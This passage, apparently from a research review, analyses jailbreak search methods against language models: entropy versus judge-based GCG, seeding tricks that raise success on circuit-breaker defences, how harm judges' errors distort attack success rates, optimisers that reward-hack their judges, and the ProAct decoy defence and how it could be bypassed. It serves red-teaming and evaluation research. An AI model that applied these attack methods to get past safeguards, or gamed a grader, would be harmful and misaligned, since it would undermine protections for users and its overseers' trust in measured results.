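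The judge itself accounts for little of the difference in time per step. Geisler and colleagues timed a step of plain GCG at 1.3 seconds and a judge-based step at 2.6 to 13.2 seconds. In the slowest case, generating responses took 3.4 seconds and scoring them took 0.6. Most of the remaining time was spent computing how each of several hundred candidate prompts would change the probability of long responses. An entropy search avoids this computation because it needs the probabilities of only one token per candidate.

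Geisler and colleagues found that on Llama 3 8B, their judge-based attacks took slower steps but still outperformed plain GCG for most running times, even when GCG ran for ten times its usual number of steps.

| Attack | Access to the target model | Supervision during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy objective with GCG | Weights | None |
| Judge-based GCG | Weights | A judge and an affirmative phrase |
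| Untargeted Jailbreak Attack | Weights, and the judge's weights as well | A judge |
| OPUR | Weights | The name of the tool or product |
| ECHO | Text of responses only | A judge trained on 29,744 rated responses |

A judge-based search needs only the text of a response, so it can run against any service that answers questions. The entropy objective needs at least the probabilities of the first token, which many commercial services don't provide.

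### Success with one response and with fifty

Beyer and colleagues tested the judge-based objective and the entropy objective in separate experiments, so the results can't be compared directly. Both experiments include plain GCG with the affirmative phrase, but with 50 responses it scores much higher in the entropy experiment on three of the four models. Different budgets are a likely reason. They fixed the entropy comparison at 250 steps, whereas they say they matched computation, adjusted for model size, when comparing models.

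Plain GCG can still serve as a common baseline. The table shows how many percentage points each objective gained or lost relative to the affirmative-response objective in its own experiment.

| Model | 1 response, judge-based | 1 response, entropy | 50 responses, judge-based | 50 responses, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | +12 | −14 | +11 | −8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5 | −8 | +3 | +5 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | +1 | −1 | +1 | −4 |
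| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | +6 | −3 | +17 | +3 |

With one response, the judge-based objective does better than the affirmative phrase on every model, and the entropy objective does worse. This is expected from their definitions, since the judge-based objective raises $p$ directly and the entropy objective stops once the openings are evenly spread. With 50 responses, the judge-based objective is clearly better than the entropy objective only on Gemma, where it leads by 19 points, more than twice the standard error of the difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two are about equal.

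This indirect comparison is only as reliable as its baseline, and plain GCG's higher scores at 50 responses left the entropy objective less room for improvement. The judge-based search may also have used more computation, about four times as much as plain GCG if both ran for the same number of steps.

The two searches also don't generate exactly the same number of responses. A judge-based search generates up to three at every step, and Beyer and colleagues leave these out of the final count, although an attacker would keep any harmful ones. The entropy search generates no responses until it has finished, so only its 50 final responses have to be generated and checked.

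The small gap at 50 responses fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that prompt search succeeds mainly by making refusals rarer.

### Why the results on circuit breakers differ

Geisler and colleagues' best-known result is a 50% success rate against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, compared with 2% for the affirmative-response objective. When Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on this defence, 4% of single responses were harmful, and the attack succeeded on only 13% of requests even with 50 responses per request.

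Geisler and colleagues obtained the 50% figure under favourable conditions. They first attacked the undefended model, kept only the requests for which that attack succeeded, and used the most harmful responses as seeds against the defended model. The search therefore began with complete harmful answers from a closely related model. The attack on the undefended model succeeded for 73% of requests. If those requests made up the subset, 50% of it is about 37% of the whole benchmark.

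With the standard affirmative phrase as the seed and all 200 requests, Geisler and colleagues' success rate was 23%. This is comparable to Beyer and colleagues' 4%, since both figures refer to one response. Several other differences could explain the remaining gap. Beyer and colleagues ran half as many steps, used half as many requests, and counted successes with StrongREJECT instead of the HarmBench judge. Geisler and colleagues report that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its responses. A judge that scores whether an answer is usable would probably mark such text down more than one that scores whether the model went along with the request.

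A good seed can also come from a source other than an earlier attack. Phrases from AdvPrefix raised the judge-based attack's success rate on circuit breakers from 23% to 48%, apparently on the full set of requests, while the same phrases with the affirmative-response objective reached only 14%. The defence is therefore much weaker than it appears from the 2% figure, but showing this required both a judge and a well-chosen starting point. The entropy objective did poorly on this defence, and it uses neither a judge nor a chosen seed.

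### Starting with entropy and switching to a judge

Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with entropy and switching later, but only to the affirmative phrase. Switching to a judge-based objective looks like a better match, although they don't propose it. A judge could reward whichever of the varied openings had led to harm, instead of forcing one fixed opening.

The two objectives also have opposite weaknesses. A judge-based search gets no useful signal until it finds a harmful response, and in Geisler and colleagues' ablation most of the improvement came after it had found one to reinforce. Five steps of entropy search on Llama 3.1 8B, followed by 50 responses per request, produced a harmful response for 64 of 100 requests. These responses could then replace the affirmative phrase as seeds. The five entropy steps and 50 responses take about as much computation as 1.3 judge-based steps.

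Drawing more responses before the search might work as well, since plain sampling and five entropy steps looked about equal on this model with the same amount of computation. A fair test of the hybrid would give a purely judge-based search the same number of initial samples.

The hybrid would probably help least on models that rarely produce harmful responses, which is where a judge-based search most needs help. On circuit breakers, five steps of entropy search produced a harmful response for only 3 requests in 100, so the judge-based search would have no harmful response to reinforce for the other 97.

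## Judge errors and the final count of successes

A judge's mistakes can affect both the search and the final count of successes in an attack experiment. A label-free objective keeps those mistakes out of the search but not the final count. The entropy objective relies on many samples, so the judge also has many chances to produce a false positive.

### How false alarms add up over 50 samples

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent. If a model refuses a request every time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 responses is

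$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

An evaluator would report an ASR@50 of about 39% for a perfectly safe model. With the same judge and only one response per request, the reported rate would be 1%.

For a model that is sometimes harmful, let $p$ be the true probability that a response is harmful, $r$ the judge's recall (the share of harmful responses it flags) and $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless responses it flags). As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the judge then flags a share $rp + f(1-p)$ of responses on average. Over $n$ independent responses, the measured chance of success is

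$$1 - \big(1 - rp - f(1-p)\big)^n$$

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, with a judge that catches all harm and has a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | True $p$ | True success over 50 | Measured success over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly safe model | 0 | 0% | 39% |
| Before the entropy search | 0.003 | 14% | 48% |
| After the entropy search | 0.045 | 90% | 94% |

False alarms distort the results most when the model is robust. They also make the search look less useful than it is, because the measured gain is 46 points and the true gain is 76.

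Missing a harmful response matters less when any one of many responses can count as a success. If its misses were independent, a judge with 17% recall would still flag at least one of ten harmful responses 85% of the time. For ASR@50, a judge that rarely flags harmless responses is therefore usually better than one that rarely misses harmful ones.

### How often real judges err

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, which GCG had drawn from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 48 harmful and 992 harmless. The table shows four of the judges. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The last column assumes independent errors.

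| Judge | False alarms (of 992) | Missed harm (of 48) | Precision | Chance of a false alarm in 50 harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 21 | 82% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 3 | 69% | 64% |
| List of refusal phrases | 27 | 7 | 60% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 35 | 22% | 90% |

The 1% in the example is therefore a realistic rate for a single response, but it can't be the rate for every judge and every kind of response. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each unmodified request from the model with circuit breakers, StrongREJECT flagged at least one response for only 9% of requests. If each response had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would have flagged at least one for practically every request. If the false-alarm rate was the same for every request, it must have been below 1 in 10,000.

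StrongREJECT evidently almost never rates a plain refusal as harmful. Its false alarms probably come mostly from answers that sound compliant but are vague, wrong or off-topic. Prompt search produces more of these answers as it removes refusals, so the false-alarm rate can rise during an attack even though the judge hasn't changed.

This may also explain why published error rates differ so much. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. Its precision was 83.5%, close to the 82% in Wan and colleagues' data, but its false-alarm rate works out at about 16%, compared with 0.6% in theirs. Nearly half of Gao's responses were harmful, while most of Wan and colleagues' were refusals that every judge recognised. Gao also tried three small general-purpose models as judges. Their precision was 81% to 94%,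 but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Gao did not tune the prompts for these judges, so they might have caught more harmful responses with better wording.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report even higher error rates for an ensemble of judges. On 859 responses with human labels, the ensemble flagged 37.9% of the safe responses and missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones. These rates can't hold for the benchmark itself. If they did, the ensemble would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but it flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack and 11.08% without one. The human-labelled set must have contained harder cases. An evaluator therefore can't apply a judge's error rate on one set of responses to another.

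Judge errors that differ between models can create a false ranking. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge raises more false alarms on one model and misses more harm on the other. In Wan and colleagues' tests, two judges ranked the same models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% on Llama-2 and 1.9% on Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

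### The human check of StrongREJECT

Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 responses that StrongREJECT had rated as harmful, taken from all their combinations of attack and model. The judge's precision was 59% on greedy responses and 54% on "borderline" sampled responses, where it had flagged only one of the responses to a request. If the 400 were split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of this 5-point gap is also about 5 points, so the judge may be no less precise on borderline responses.

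They then corrected their success rates. For one response, they say they multiplied the measured rate by the greedy precision. For 50, they estimated the chance that at least one flagged response was really harmful. If the judge flags $m$ responses to a request and each flag is correct with probability $\pi$, independently, that chance is

$$1 - (1-\pi)^m$$

If each flagged response is a real success with probability $\pi = 0.54$, independently of the others, a request with one flagged response has a 54% chance of having at least one real success. The chance rises to 79% with two flagged responses and 98% with five. Most successful requests had several flagged responses, so correcting for judge errors hardly changed the success rates at 50 responses.

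The table compares some of the published corrections with two recalculations. The first applies the stated 59% to the single-response rates. The second assumes that the flags on a request are either all correct or all wrong, which means multiplying the rate at 50 responses by 0.54.

| Attack and model | 1 response, measured | 1 response, published correction | 1 response, × 0.59 | 50 responses, measured | 50 responses, published correction | 50 responses, × 0.54 |
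|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| GCG, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GCG, Gemma 3 1B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Judge-based GCG, Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| PAIR, Gemma 3 1B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The published single-response corrections fit a factor of about 0.8 across all the attacks, not the 0.59 given in the stated method. Beyer and colleagues may have used a different precision figure for these rates, or misreported the one they used. Their table of corrected rates has other errors. One rate rises from 0.03 to 0.04, although removing false alarms can only lower it, and another appears as 0.9 where the measured rate was 0.12. Using the stated 59% would give lower single-response success rates, so the advantage of sampling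 over a single response would be larger than the published corrections suggest.

The assumption of independent errors is a bigger concern, because it is why the rates at 50 responses barely change. If the judge misclassifies one kind of answer to a request, it will probably misclassify the next such answer too, and five flags are then little more evidence than one. For example, Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses, 32 of which looked like refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Sampling more refusals of those requests would have produced more false flags.

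Assuming that the flags on a request are either all right or all wrong is too pessimistic, since a request with 20 flagged responses is more likely to have a real success than a request with one. The true rates probably lie between the two corrected rates, which are 0.39 and 0.70 for GCG on Gemma. Both corrections ignore harm that the judge missed, and counting it would raise the rates.

### A larger audit

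*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a later study from the same group, checked StrongREJECT on many more responses. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) attacked four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with direct requests, GCG, judge-based GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. Under their lenient labelling rules, an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

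People rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, a precision of 22%. The paper swaps the percentages, reporting 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. That can't be right, because it also reports that responses became rarer at each step up the five-point harm scale, which would be impossible if 78% were in the top three levels. The low precision is partly due to the mix of attacks, which included Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

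They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Average accuracy was only slightly above 50%, so they compare the judges to a coin flip. That comparison overstates how poor the judges are in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already marked every response in the test as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. The result shows that a second judge does little to separate the first judge's real successes from its false positives.

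On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so agreement between judges does not solve the problem either. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that all the other judges had misjudged. These shared errors are further evidence that mistakes depend on the request and the kind of answer, and so are not independent.

Schwinn and colleagues correct the reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, as in the pessimistic column above. In their main example, this correction moves Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps when the judge's errors are at least partly independent, but a person still has to check requests on which the judge is consistently wrong.

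### What this means for the entropy results

Beyer and colleagues' corrected rates don't include the entropy objective. Its results are probably more sensitive to false alarms than those of the affirmative-response objective, because the judge flagged fewer responses per broken request. After 250 steps on Gemma, the judge flagged 6% of the entropy search's responses, or about three in every 50. The 79% of requests with at least one flag had about four each on average, compared with 11 or 12 for each request the affirmative search broke.

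The Beta distributions fitted earlier to these success rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of judge errors. If 54% of flags are correct and errors are independent, the entropy objective's success rate over 50 responses falls from 0.79 to about 0.65, and the affirmative objective's falls from 0.87 to about 0.81. The gap between them doubles from 8 to 16 points. Correlated errors would lower both rates further.

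The judge's actual precision could also differ between the two. The entropy search produces more weak answers, which could lower precision because a small scoring error can push a weak answer over the threshold. But its more natural wording might make its answers easier to grade than the distorted text that some attacks produce. A person could check this by reading every response from Gemma that the judge flagged, since there are only about 300 out of 5,000.

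### When a search exploits its judge

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving the intended goal. Prompt optimisers can do this without access to the judge's internals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that found that a judge gave high marks for certain keywords, then rewrote the prompt so that every answer began with boilerplate full of them. The task was unrelated to jailbreaking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives an example of an optimised prompt that scored 0.90 with a flawed grader but had a true score of 0.38. The experimenters had suggested hacking to the optimiser, so the example shows that such prompts exist but not how often a search would find them without that suggestion.

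A jailbreak search could learn to produce responses that sound dangerous but contain nothing useful. It would then report successes that no attacker could use, and a developer might spend time fixing the wrong weakness. Judges can also make the opposite error. Gao found that changes to the surrounding text can make them miss harmful content, and a search that relied on such a judge would discard prompts that had worked.

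The evidence on judge-based jailbreak searches is mixed. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge separated harmful from harmless responses with an AUROC of 0.64 for plain GCG but only 0.48 for judge-based GCG. This drop would be expected if the judge-based search had found responses that confuse judges. But JailJudge had not guided the search, so the explanation requires a weakness that several judges share.

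Beyer and colleagues' experiment with Geisler and colleagues' judge-based attack, however, showed no sign of large-scale exploitation of errors specific to one judge. Originally, the HarmBench classifier guided the search and StrongREJECT graded the results. When StrongREJECT did both, the results were similar. If the search had mainly exploited its own judge's errors, the attack should have looked much more successful. The experiment can't detect errors that both judges make.

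Huang and colleagues also had three commercial models, which played no part in the search, grade their Untargeted Jailbreak Attack, which GPTFuzzer had guided. The table shows success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 AdvBench requests:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted Jailbreak Attack | 92% | 61% | 78% |
| Plain GCG | 81% | 30% | 45% |
| ECLIPSE, which uses a language model to write suffixes | 93% | 61% | 38% |

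The untargeted attack's success rate varies by 31 points across the three judges. The judges disagree even more about plain GCG, which uses no judge in its search, so the 31-point gap doesn't mean that the untargeted attack exploited GPTFuzzer. All three judges also give the untargeted attack a higher success rate than plain GCG, so its advantage is unlikely to come only from GPTFuzzer's mistakes. Its lead over ECLIPSE is less certain, because it appears only when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge.

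Using separate judges is a useful precaution, but judges share errors, so human labels are the better test. Running judge-based and label-free searches on the same model and using human labels to compare the precision of their responses would show how much a judge-based search gains from its judge's errors.

### ProAct: misleading the attacker's judge

ProAct, a defence first released in 2025, deliberately exploits judge errors. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, observe that an ordinary refusal causes an attacker's search to continue. ProAct therefore replaces the refusal with a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, so the search stops early with a useless prompt.

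ProAct first checks whether the target model has refused. If so, a second model writes a decoy based on a short summary of the request. Another model stands in for the attacker's judge and returns the decoy for revision until it looks harmful or the budget runs out. ProAct doesn't change normal answers, so most ordinary users are unaffected, but someone whose harmless request the model wrongly refused could receive a decoy.

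Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct against four attacks in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. On HarmBench requests to Qwen2.5-7B, ProAct cut PAIR's success rate from 57% to 3% and that of X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, from 100% to 52%. The defence was sometimes much weaker. On another benchmark, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell only from 95% to 74%.

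These tests may favour the defence because GPT-4.1-mini served as both the attacker's judge and the model that ProAct used to test its decoys. The decoys might fool a different judge less often. The success rates also come from the attack programs' own reports. A judge fooled by a decoy would count it as a success, so a drop in these rates implies that some further check classified the decoys as harmless.

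ProAct would do little to hinder an entropy search. Someone with the model's weights can run the search, or judge-based GCG, without the defence. On a hosted service, the outcome would depend on which probabilities the service returned. The search would work as before if it received the target model's probabilities, because ProAct acts only after the model has refused. With probabilities from the model that writes the decoys, the search would raise the entropy of the wrong distribution.

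The defence would cause more trouble when the attacker samples responses and looks for a harmful one. In the worked example, the model still refuses the optimised prompt 55% of the time, so about 27 of 50 responses would become decoys and about two would be harmful. If every decoy fooled the attacker's judge, only about one in 13 flagged responses would be harmful. An attacker who stopped at the first flagged response would usually get a decoy.

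The service would still have returned the harmful responses, though, so the true ASR@50 would remain 90%. If the judge counted the decoys as harmful responses, the evaluator would measure nearly 100%, and would get much the same result for a model that refused every time. To measure the model's own robustness, the evaluator would have to switch ProAct off or use a judge that can recognise its decoys.
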